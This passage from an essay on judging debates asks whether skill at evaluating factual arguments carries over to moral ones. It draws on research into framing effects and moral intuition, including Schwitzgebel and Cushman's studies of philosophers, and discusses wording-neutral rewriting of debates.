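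None of these studies appears to have tested a debiasing technique. The closest, from politics, is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), which includes a condition in which the AI system had to write messages of human length at human speed. But it measured how far people's attitudes moved, not how well they judged the arguments. Carro and colleagues used only AI judges in their 2025 study of debates on subjective questions. They name this as a limitation because a judge's prior beliefs matter so much on such questions.

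### Does skill at judging factual arguments carry over?

Without such tests, the case for using these techniques on moral debates depends on whether their benefits would carry over from factual ones. One view is that they should, because a logical flaw is the same in any subject. An argument that assumes its conclusion is circular whether it concerns debtors or bus lanes. If the councillor has learned to ask whether someone who doubted the conclusion would accept a premise, she can ask it about both. The Princeton students who mapped philosophy papers improved at law school admission questions on other subjects, which suggests that such skills can transfer between fields.

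The opposing view is that moral arguments mostly succeed or fail on their premises, and that people accept moral premises by intuition. Sýkora and colleagues summarise the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's theory as holding that moral judgements come mainly from automatic processes and that conscious reasoning then justifies them. If so, a judge who got better at checking inferences would still accept whichever premises felt right, and the debaters would compete to make theirs feel right.

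Some evidence suggests that a few words or cases can change which principles people accept. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012) asked philosophers about the doctrine of double effect, which holds that killing someone as a means to an end is worse than killing him as a side effect. The doctrine was endorsed by 62% of those who had seen dilemmas in one order and 46% of those who had seen them in the other. This difference disappeared in the larger 2015 study (59% against 62%). But in that study, philosophers who had read about the trapdoor were more likely than those who had read about the push to say that harming someone face to face is morally better than harming him impersonally (32% against 22%).

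The philosophers' results don't refute the first view. Earlier research that Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite found philosophers better than other people at puzzles with tempting wrong answers, and philosophy graduate students better at evaluating arguments. Participants in Schwitzgebel and Cushman's own experiment judged cases and had no arguments to evaluate. A philosopher might be excellent at spotting a circular argument and still choose premises based on how a case is worded. Skill at checking inferences probably does carry over, but it protects only part of a moral judgement.

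This makes neutral rewriting harder for moral debates than for factual ones. In the debate about the debtors, the rewriter has to choose between saying that publication "punishes" people and saying that it "informs" the other residents. Either word favours one side, and a phrase such as "makes the names public" leaves out the first debater's point. The organiser could show each wording to a different group of judges and distrust the result if the groups' verdicts differ.

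The councillor can't run that check properly by herself. In the disease and nuclear cases, people's second answers were closer to those others gave under the opposite wording, as expected if the first wording still influenced them. If she read both versions of the debate and reached the same verdict twice, the first version might have determined both verdicts.
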